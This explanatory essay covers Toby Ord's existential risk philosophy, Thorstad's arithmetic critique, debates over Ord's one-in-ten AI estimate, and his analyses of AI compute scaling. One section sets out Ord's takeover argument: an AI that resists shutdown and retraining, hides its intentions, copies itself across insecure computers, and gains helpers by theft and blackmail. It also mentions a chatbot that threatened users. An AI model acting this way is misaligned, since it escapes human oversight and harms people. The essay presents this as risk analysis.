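# Toby Ord on existential risk from AI and on AI scaling trends

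## Who is Toby Ord, and why does he put existential risk first?

Toby Ord (born 1979) is an Australian moral philosopher at Oxford University, known for his work on existential risk, the risk that some event will permanently destroy humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of such a catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six. He judged the largest single danger to be unaligned artificial intelligence (AI whose aims conflict with human interests), at one in ten. Since 2025 he has also written essays on the computing power that AI progress consumes and what its rising cost means for governing AI. His concern about AI rests on a more general argument about how much humanity stands to lose, and that argument has drawn serious criticism.

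Ord studied computer science in Melbourne before an interest in ethics led him to philosophy. He moved to Oxford in 2003 and wrote his doctorate there under John Broome and Derek Parfit. After working out that his money could do hundreds of times as much good for people in poverty as for himself, he launched Giving What We Can in 2009 with the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people had joined by the time of Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026). He also helped to start effective altruism, the wider movement that uses evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good.

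He came to existential risk late and reluctantly. He recalls in the book that, next to present suffering, the future seemed "so much less visceral; so much more abstract". He told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, that his mind was changed partly by conversations with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002. Ord worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2014 until it closed in 2024. The profile *Toby Ord*, published by Forethought, a research organisation he is affiliated with, lists him as a Senior Researcher at Oxford who has advised Google DeepMind and the United Nations.

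### What an existential catastrophe destroys

Ord defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He describes three kinds of catastrophe that would leave humanity "locked into a bad set of futures". Humanity might go extinct. Civilisation might collapse everywhere with no way to recover, leaving the survivors as foragers for good on a ruined planet. Or civilisation might survive in a terrible and permanent form, such as a global totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow.

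For Ord, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys humanity's long-term potential, whatever its death toll. He thinks a nuclear war with North Korea would be a terrible disaster but would pose little threat to that potential, so he doesn't count it. A permanent tyranny counts, even if it kills comparatively few people. The reasoning goes back to Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. Counted in deaths, the second is about one per cent worse, but Parfit thought it many times worse because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants.

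Ord considers how many descendants we could have in order to measure what a catastrophe would take away, not to forecast the future. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. If that million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would be sixteen, which Ord calls just old enough to get into serious trouble. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, enough for trillions of lives. Ord also knows of no fundamental obstacle to settling other star systems, where humanity could have trillions of years.

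A long future carries moral weight only if the people in it count, and Ord told Fitch that they "don't count any less than we do". Economists commonly discount future benefits by some percentage for every year of delay, partly because those benefits may never arrive, and sometimes also because of pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Ord accepts the first reason but rejects the second. According to the forum essay *The discount rate is not zero*, he discounts only by the "catastrophe rate", the yearly chance that humanity fails to survive. With a pure time preference of one per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and extending the future to a billion years would add almost no value.

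Ord does not want his case to rest entirely on future people, though. Arguments about small probabilities of vast benefits persuade only some people, and he has said that he wanted a case with wider appeal. He therefore adds two arguments that a reader can accept without being a utilitarian. The first is that about a hundred billion people came before the present generation and built up its knowledge and institutions, all of which a catastrophe would squander. The second treats humanity as an agent with its own virtues and vices. On this view, a species lacks prudence if it gambles with its survival, and a generation lacks patience if it puts all later ones at risk for its own convenience.

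Ord points out that the world spends less on preventing existential catastrophe than on ice cream, which is odd if the stakes are this high. Part of his explanation is that safety is a global public good. A country with a twentieth of the world's people that paid for everyone's protection would bear the full cost but get only a twentieth of the benefit to people alive today, so each country has a reason to wait for others to pay. Firms have no better incentive, because they can't charge people for protection that everyone gets anyway. People not yet born have the most to lose, but they can't buy protection or vote for it. Governments also usually learn from disasters after they happen, and they can't learn that way from a disaster that can only happen once.

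### Safety first, then the Long Reflection

Ord therefore argues that humanity should proceed in three stages. It should first reach what he calls existential security by reducing today's risks and building institutions that keep them low permanently. Only then should it begin the Long Reflection, a public conversation, possibly centuries long, about what to do with its potential. This would cover questions such as whether people should alter their own biology and who should govern an expanding number of planets. Mistakes here could also squander the future, but a safe humanity would have no reason to rush. In the third stage, humanity would act on its answers.

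The plan is attractive because it seems to require so little agreement. People with quite different hopes can all want to keep the future open. Ord does not assume that humanity should pursue one unified vision, and he told Fitch that it might be best to settle millions of worlds and let each go its own way.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the plan is less neutral than it looks. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Ord's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart. They describe the field as dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism (the hope of moving beyond human biology), total utilitarianism (the more happy lives, the better) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future should settle many of our choices). They grant that Ord's definition leaves open what "potential" means, but say that in practice he gives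 it a specific meaning. He ends the book with an admiring picture of expansion into space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe without explaining why a good future would need farming or cities. Someone who cares most about equality or virtue might not find a billion years without industry abhorrent.

They also find the plan circular. We can't tell which events threaten humanity's potential until we decide what that potential is, but Ord postpones that decision until after humanity is safe. Getting to safety will itself involve choices on which people's values conflict. For example, a transhumanist sees a slowdown in technology as a loss of potential, while a more cautious person may see it as protection. The definition also sets no threshold for how much potential must be lost or how sure we must be that the loss is permanent.

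Cremer and Kemp's underlying complaint is about who gets to decide. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes total utilitarians as a fraction, and they point out that a few elite universities and a handful of very rich donors sustain most of the field. They acknowledge that this does not make the field's views false, but they think it reckless to rely on those views alone. In the later book version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they add that the approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to the risk. The philosopher Émile Torres, once a contributor to the field, has made a harsher case, notably in the essay *Against Longtermism* (2021). Torres argues that "potential" in the writings of Bostrom and Ord amounts to a programme of posthuman expansion, and that anyone who treats the loss of that potential as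 the worst possible outcome will find present suffering trivial by comparison and may excuse terrible acts to prevent that loss.

Ord wrote *The Precipice* before these attacks, but the book suggests an answer. He invites readers to put whatever they value into the future, such as beauty, freedom or understanding, and says that safeguarding humanity is not the only issue in the world and that people need not give up everything else they care about. The best reply to the circularity charge comes from Cremer and Kemp themselves. They concede that almost nobody wants certain futures, such as nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove plausibly good options on nearly any view. People can therefore object to losing every possible future without a theory of which one is best.

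That reply works well for extinction and for much of the worry about AI, since a system that killed or permanently subjugated everyone would defeat almost anyone's hopes. It works much less well for the other categories, because people with different values will disagree about what counts as a dystopia and how much progress is worth giving up for safety. Ord's one in six estimate combines all these categories, though journalists regularly misreport it as the chance of extinction. I think Cremer and Kemp are also right that the appeals to ancestors and virtues show why extinction should matter under many moral theories, but don't show that the deep future outweighs everything else.

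### Thorstad's arithmetic

David Thorstad accepts nearly all of Ord's claims about values but disputes the calculations. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and its published successor, *High risk, low reward*, he accepts that future lives count fully and that existential risk is high, then argues that high risk makes reducing it less valuable than people suppose.

The model he uses is Ord's own. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, had already noticed that on a simple and natural set of assumptions the value comes out "large, but not overwhelming", and a short version of the model appears in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Suppose every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. The chance of surviving one century is (1−r), of surviving two (1−r)², and so on, so the expected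 value of the future is

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

At Ord's r of one in six this comes to 5v. The trillions of possible lives have shrunk to five centuries' worth.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself plus v(1−r)/r for everything after it, which sums to v/r. Multiply the two and r cancels:

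fr × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth the same as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, and eliminating this century's risk is worth only v. When the risk is higher, a given fractional cut is more likely to save the world, but the world can then expect less time afterwards. The result is worse for Ord if the cut f is measured in percentage points, because its value is then fv/r, which falls as the risk r rises.

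The value fv is still large. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of all human life, which would justify spending far more than the world spends now. Thorstad agrees that further work on existential risk could be quite valuable, but he disputes that it is astronomically more valuable than, say, relieving poverty.

He tests several assumptions that might support that claim. With risk at 20 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if the value of each century grows linearly, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century yields only five-ninths of v. The value does become very large under the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, which holds that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The table gives Thorstad's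 figures for a one-tenth cut in this century's risk, with risk at 20 per cent a century during the time of perils.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Ord puts natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. If humanity faced Ord's one-in-six risk per century for three centuries and then only the natural risks, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 116v, more than a thousand times what the simple model gives.

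### Will the risk really fall?

Ord thinks the present period must be short mainly because humanity could not survive this level of risk for long. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and about one chance in 9,000 of lasting fifty. So it will either reduce the risk or destroy itself. The inference is sound, but it shows only that the period will end, whether in ruin or safety. To argue that it could end in safety, Ord relies on the idea that people cause the greatest risks and can therefore stop causing them. Thomas Adamczewski, who wrote up the model in 2017 as *The expected value of the long-term future*, reports that Ord also suggested later generations may take more interest in reducing risk.

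Thorstad replies that the pessimists' own reasoning suggests that risk will grow, since they think it is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord answers that wisdom can catch up, but Thorstad finds this weak. Risk would have to fall more than 1,600-fold to go from one in six to one in 10,000. One virtue Ord hopes for is greater unity among nations. But India and China each hold more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so merging all nations into a single actor would multiply the number of people either has reason to protect by less than seven. For a country with a twentieth of the world's people, the factor would be twenty, still far short of 1,600. As for patience, voters would probably throw out a government much more patient than they are.

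The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a mechanism that Ord does not. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, and under some conditions that spending drives risk towards zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord and others blame technology, and that it assumes societies spend their resources optimally. Ord's own explanation of why safety is neglected supports the second objection, because if nations undersupply safety as a public good, wealth alone will not fix that.

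Ord, however, expects risk to keep rising each century unless people act. He treats existential security as a goal that people have to achieve, so a different one of Thorstad's formulas applies. Cutting every century's risk by a fraction f is worth (v/r) × f/(1−f), which grows without limit as f approaches one. If the risk per century is one in six, a lasting cut of 99.9 per cent would be worth about 6,000v. Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today could have effects on that scale for millions of years, and Ord has not described one in detail. But even a modest chance of building one would make the effort worth a great deal.

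Commenters on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* disagreed about how unlikely a short time of perils is. One argued that risk was low for nearly all of human history, so if we accept the surprising claim that it has jumped, a return to low levels is not much more surprising. Another replied that a permanent jump or a slow oscillation fits the same history. The first then allowed that such general considerations might count against a short time of perils by between ten to one and a thousand to one. In the example above, the one-tenth cut would be worth about 12v at ten to one and 0.2v at a thousand to one.

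The level of later risk matters just as much. Even a risk of one in 10,000 per century implies an average survival of only about a million years, a thousandth of the time the Earth has left. A commenter on a similar model, in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, objects that a fixed minimum risk like this amounts to assuming that a long-lived advanced civilisation is impossible. If the minimum is one in ten million instead, the 116v becomes about 116,000v, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the hypothesis holds is worth more than 100v. Thorstad deserves credit for showing that the astronomical claim depends on these quantities, which nobody can measure, but he has not shown that the claim is false.

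In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk, because the question is too large for one paper. This leaves a gap in his case, since AI is central to Ord's and accounts for about three-fifths of his one-in-six risk estimate. If the danger lies mainly in the transition to very capable AI, it may not recur each century as the simple model assumes. But removing AI's one-in-ten risk would still leave a risk of roughly one in fifteen each century, which makes the future worth 14v, far from astronomical value. The other risks would have to fall as well, and Thorstad doesn't address whether AI would lower or raise them.

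Some longtermists have a different objection to putting existential risk first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects rival preventing catastrophe in expected value, even for people who accept strong longtermism, partly because some futures that avoid catastrophe may be far better than others. To compare such projects, Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity over time as a curve and measures any action by the area it adds underneath, whether the action prevents an early end or improves the values that guide later centuries. His plan leaves most of the work on values to the Long Reflection, but that work can wait only if nothing fixes humanity's values before the reflection begins.

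## Why does he give unaligned AI a one in ten chance of catastrophe?

Ord's plan fails if something settles humanity's future before the Long Reflection begins, and he thinks the greatest danger of that kind is an AI system that takes control. He makes the argument in about a dozen pages of *The Precipice*. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020) is a shortened reprint, and the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the pages in full.

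### The argument for a takeover

Ord starts with a 2016 survey that asked more than 300 leading machine learning researchers when AI would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average they gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2061 and a 10 per cent chance by 2025. Ord takes this as evidence of what experts find plausible, not as a reliable forecast. His caution is sensible, since some participants answered a question about all occupations instead of all tasks, and their 50 per cent date was 2138, as he reports in a footnote.

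He then argues that humans control their own future, while chimpanzees and blackbirds do not, because humans have unmatched mental abilities. If researchers built a system that surpassed people in almost every domain, humanity would lose the advantage that put it in charge. People might keep control if the system always obeyed them, or if its goals matched theirs, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee either.

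To show why, Ord looks at reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. For example, an agent that plays Atari games gets reward when it scores points. Designers can write the reward function (the rule for what earns reward) by hand, or the agent can infer one by watching an expert. Ord doubts that either method will capture human values. Those values are too subtle to write down, researchers are far from being able to infer them from behaviour, and people disagree with each other and change their minds. Any attempt in the near term would therefore leave out important things. That might not matter much in a weak system, but a powerful one could remake the world around its flawed version of our values. Some developers won't even try to capture human values, because they want to win wars or make money.

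People could try to switch off a system that misbehaves, but a system that is trying to maximise its reward has a reason to prevent this, because it will get less reward once it is off. It doesn't need to feel fear or have an urge to survive. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its reward function and try to acquire more resources. Since people would interfere if they noticed, it would also have a reason to hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. Sceptics joke that such a system would have to be smart enough to conquer the world but too stupid to realise that nobody wanted this. Ord replies that it would realise this. The unsolved problem is how to build a system that responds by correcting its aims instead of overpowering the people who object to them.

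Ord thinks an AI system could take control of the world without robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to get millions of people to fight for them. An AI system with internet access could hide thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, then take over millions more machines. It could use them to steal money and pay people to help it, or win helpers through blackmail and propaganda. Human criminals have already done all of this. The last step, from a criminal empire to control of the world, is more speculative. Ord suggests that the system might improve its own intelligence, invent new weapons, manipulate world leaders, or get its human followers to cripple everyone else with weapons of mass destruction. He offers this story as a lower bound, because a more intelligent system might find a route that people can't foresee.

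Ord argues that people could still build something this dangerous because it takes only a few researchers who don't believe in the danger. Even someone who put the risk at 10 per cent might go ahead if they expected to get most of the benefits. Governments can restrain reckless companies, but the same problem arises between governments, and no authority above them can solve it.

### The numbers

Ord gives his best guess for each existential risk over the next hundred years:

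| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as lasting dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
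| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The rows add up to about 19 per cent, or 18 per cent if the risks are independent, so the total of one in six is approximate. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. If only the AI estimate changed, the total would be roughly one in ten at the low end and more than one in three at the high end.

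Only natural risks have a long record. If they had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction each century, humanity would have had about two chances in a billion of surviving the 2,000 centuries it has existed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the longer fossil record of the genus *Homo* to put natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) relays a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not.

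### Where one in ten comes from

No such record exists for AI. In the book, Ord says that he starts from the overall view of the expert community, which he takes to be about a one in two chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive within the century. Since he ends at one in ten, a reader can infer that he gives such agents about a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe. He confirmed this in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, where he gave humanity an 80 per cent chance of getting through the transition still in charge of its future. The calculation is therefore

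0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

He doesn't explain why the second number is one in five. He puts no probabilities on the separate steps of the takeover argument, which could support 5 per cent or 50 per cent about as well as 20 per cent. He cites the 2016 survey again, in which half the respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effects of such AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Researchers were still concerned in a more recent survey of 2,778 AI authors, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But these answers are opinions too, and many of the respondents may have heard the same arguments that persuaded Ord.

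One in ten is Ord's degree of belief, not a measure of how often such things happen. Like his total, it covers more than extinction, so his figure for extinction by AI must be lower, as a commenter points out in *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*. It already allows for people recognizing the danger and responding. Ord thinks that if they carried on as usual, the total risk would be about twice as high, or one in three.

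It is less clear what he means by "unaligned". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he mostly describes systems that pursue their own aims, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI. If the one in ten leaves out misuse and gradual handover, his estimate for all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe should be higher.

### Why a very low estimate is hard to defend

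Some critics have arrived at estimates hundreds of times lower than Ord's. He had already thought about how far to trust very small numbers. In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), he, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered arguments that particle colliders are almost certain not to destroy the Earth. The chance of disaster, they pointed out, has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed).

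Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their reasoning contains a serious error, in which case the real risk is one in a thousand. The possible error then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that it is wrong.

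James Fodor's critique of *The Precipice* on the Effective Altruism Forum is a good test of this lesson. He agrees that AI able to outperform humans is about as likely as not this century. He then gives a 10 per cent chance each to the AI gaining the power to dominate humanity, having a reason to do so, and either causing extinction or keeping control permanently. This gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005,

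or one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate.

Fodor thinks Ord overstates the importance of intelligence. Human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Hitler and Stalin were not the most intelligent people of their generation, and they took over governments that already existed. A system without a body might struggle to win the kind of loyalty they had. Fodor also objects that Ord assumes a machine that maximises reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. He adds that an AI in power might later change its values.

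The objection about intelligence is weaker than it looks, because Ord was using the word broadly. He told Wiblin and colleagues that humans owe their position to their ability to communicate, learn and work in teams as well as to intelligence in the narrow sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, similarly replied to Fodor that future AI might have more of whatever mental abilities allow someone to gain power. He added that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as people were doing with each other during the Covid pandemic. But Shah agreed with Fodor that Ord's argument relies too heavily on reward maximisers. That criticism matters because it affects the step that gives the system a motive.

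Shah also put his own numbers into Fodor's four steps and got about 1 per cent. But he thought it more realistic that many AI systems would seize power together, and when he changed the steps to allow for that, he got about 8 per cent. Breaking the problem into parts makes the reasoning easier to check, but the answer can depend heavily on how someone divides it.

"Probing the Improbable" applies here. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Fodor's four steps miss the way a catastrophe would happen, and that if they do, Ord's one in ten is right. That possibility alone contributes a 1 per cent risk, twenty times Fodor's whole estimate. Ord's estimate is much less sensitive to this kind of doubt. An even chance that his entire argument was worthless and the true risk was zero would only halve it.

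Other people who take the problem seriously give estimates in between. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Ord's own institute, put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He said Ord's estimate for AI was the only one of Ord's risk estimates he meaningfully disagreed with, and he still thought the risk high enough to justify a lot of work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), assigned probabilities to six premises and initially estimated the risk at about 5 per cent by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 per cent, which is more alarming than Ord's estimate because it covers about half as many years.

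### Are the numbers too precise?

A different complaint is that nobody can make estimates like these at all. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote for an exercise in finding flaws, cites psychological research showing that experts often forecast political and economic events worse than simple rules. Forecasters can improve if they learn how their predictions turned out, but nobody gets that feedback on predictions about the end of the world. The four disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* adds that readers may anchor on Ord's figures, and calls his margin of only a factor of three surprisingly confident.

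Ord replies that the exact number matters less than people think. Someone who put the risk at one in 100 would still have to treat it as a key global priority. He also thinks that one in 100 and one in ten are closer than they look, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move a person from one to the other. Evidence eleven times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one would be enough to raise the probability from one in 100 to one in ten.

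That is a good reason to work on AI risk, but it doesn't justify ranking AI first. If the risk from AI were one in 100, it would rank below engineered pandemics, and Ord's estimate of total risk would drop from one in six to about one in thirteen. He recommends dividing resources in proportion to the size of each risk when people have no idea which are easier to reduce, so a tenfold error about AI would greatly change its share.

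### What changed after the book

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord explains that the leading AI systems when he wrote *The Precipice* were game-players, trained by reinforcement learning to beat an opponent. Language models had since replaced them, and he thought this had mixed effects on risk.

One benefit was that language models are not agents by default, so the takeover argument does not directly apply to them. Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of them, but thought a safe non-agent system might help with that problem, or that governments might ban advanced agents and still allow other systems. Language models had also read about a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat each other. They can answer hard questions about human values, which game-playing systems know nothing about, so the difficulty has shifted from teaching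 a system what people value to getting it to care. Ord also thought models that learn from human text might improve quickly up to the human level and then slow down.

On the other hand, language models need enormous amounts of computing power, which had made once cautious and academic laboratories dependent on large companies. Ord worried about the race that followed. In 2023 Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google in search, and released a chatbot that threatened some of its users. Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and rushing language models into its products. Ord feared that companies that understood the danger less would push the laboratories to take more risks and make it harder for them to stop.

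He counted the political response as good news. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, leading scientists had warned publicly of extinction, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Ord had also welcomed.

Ord gave no new number for AI. He said his original figures were heavily rounded and none had changed much. When 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, asked him in 2025 whether the one in ten had gone up or down, he said he wasn't sure. He called it a gift that AI had learned from human writing and did not start out as an agent, and said luck had contributed more to safety than deliberate effort had. But he was very concerned about the race to develop AI, and saw evidence that companies would cut corners to win.

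### How does one in ten compare with estimates in 2026?

By 2026 people in AI regularly exchanged estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a disaster such as human extinction. The economist and columnist Tim Harford collects several in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10 per cent "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

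Hubinger and Ord both give a figure of 10 per cent, but Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic because it covers a decade rather than a century and counts only extinction. If the risk were the same every decade, his figure would come to 65 per cent over a century, and Ord's to about 1 per cent a decade. But Ord thinks the risk comes mainly from the arrival of AI that outperforms humans, so it would not be spread evenly. Someone who was certain that such AI would arrive within ten years, and who accepted Ord's one in five chance of existential catastrophe if it does, would put the risk this decade at 20 per cent. Hubinger may therefore be no more pessimistic than Ord about whether humanity can control such AI, and may simply expect it sooner.

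The same reasoning could raise Ord's own estimate. His one in two chance that such AI would arrive this century came from experts who mostly thought it was decades away. If he now considered its arrival nearly certain and kept his one in five chance of catastrophe if it arrives, his overall estimate would roughly double. He did not make that change in 2024 or 2025, and the good luck he described with language models might be a reason to lower the one in five instead.

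Forecasts can also differ in what they count as a disaster. Harford reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Ord would count a permanent AI takeover even if it killed nobody, but would not count a billion deaths if humanity could recover.

Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers does much good. A useful forecast needs a clear outcome and a deadline so that people can check it, but nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction. He suspects that many predictions are really small talk or bids for attention, and that the focus on AI takes attention away from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The last criticism doesn't fit Ord well, since most of his table is about other risks. Harford also describes a computer company that carefully forecast the world's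 demand for computing power but never asked what form it would take, and so failed to prepare for laptops and games consoles. Ord's estimate has a similar limitation, because it stayed at one in ten while AI changed from game-players to language models. A government that knew only the number would not have learned which kind of system it needed to control.

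## What does he find in AI's scaling trends, and have later results borne him out?

Ord took the arrival date of very capable AI from expert surveys. Since January 2025 he has looked instead at what companies pay for progress, especially in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Companies can spend compute in three ways. In pre-training, a language model learns from trillions of words to predict the next piece of text. In the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, it attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and is rewarded for correct answers, which teaches it to reason step by step. Inference scaling means spending more compute each time someone uses the finished model, usually by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, inference costs money every time the model answers a question.

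### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which Forethought also published, Ord goes back to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They tracked loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and found that it fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ord defines accuracy, a, as the inverse of loss. The compute needed for a given accuracy is then

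C = k × a²⁰,

where k is a constant. Halving the loss doubles the accuracy, which takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Even a 10 per cent gain in accuracy takes nearly seven times as much.

This is hard to see on the usual charts because their compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. OpenAI used such an axis in September 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model, whose scores on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students rose in a nearly straight line. Each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute by the same factor, even though the line looks like steady progress. On an ordinary axis, the curve would rise steeply and then almost flatten. Ord points out that computer scientists associate this pattern with brute force, meaning methods that try every possible answer.

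How bad this is depends on how useful a lower loss is. Part of the loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself, which no model can remove, so halving the loss is an odd target. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each jump should have cut the loss by only about a fifth under the 2020 law, yet people could easily tell the models apart.

Ord agrees that progress over time has been impressive, but he finds progress per unit of compute poor. Companies had been increasing the compute in their training runs about fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, so "effective compute" grew about twelvefold a year. Better methods reduce the compute needed for every gain, he says, but don't change how steeply that requirement rises from one gain to the next. He could still see why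 companies kept spending, because AI that replaced much of human labour would be worth an enormous amount, and systems might become good enough to find better methods themselves before the money ran out.

### Where the gains from reasoning came from

By early 2025 Ord thought pre-training might have reached its practical limit. Employees at leading companies were telling reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains, possibly because good text was running out. In October he wrote that pre-training scaling had stalled. Scores had kept rising with reasoning models, so he tried to work out how much of their improvement came from RL and how much from the extra inference.

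Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he presumed was its base model. He plotted how Sonnet 3.7's score rose with the number of tokens (pieces of text) it wrote, then measured how far Sonnet 3.5 fell below that line at its usual output length. He attributed that gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens.

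| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from inference scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This result covers one model on three tests with definite answers. If Sonnet 3.7 had a better base model than Ord presumed, the share of the gain due to RL would be even smaller. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, had credited about half the gain to each source after looking at the reasoning model with its reasoning turned off. Even then, the model wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's, and Ord's method corrects for this.

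The split also depends partly on how the gain is attributed. Without RL, the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so some of the gain from longer reasoning is also due to RL. Ord's division is most useful for working out who pays. If most of the gain comes from inference, users must pay for it again with every question, and rules that apply only to training compute will not cover it.

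Measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 fit the first half of this account. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica credits much of the gain to RL. But o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from inference, which Ord tried to separate.

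### Why he thought cheap RL was nearly over

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, Ord examined OpenAI's chart for o1. Its two panels each cover roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. The score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with more inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with more RL compute. The RL slope is about half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ord therefore inferred that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 is roughly consistent with this, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

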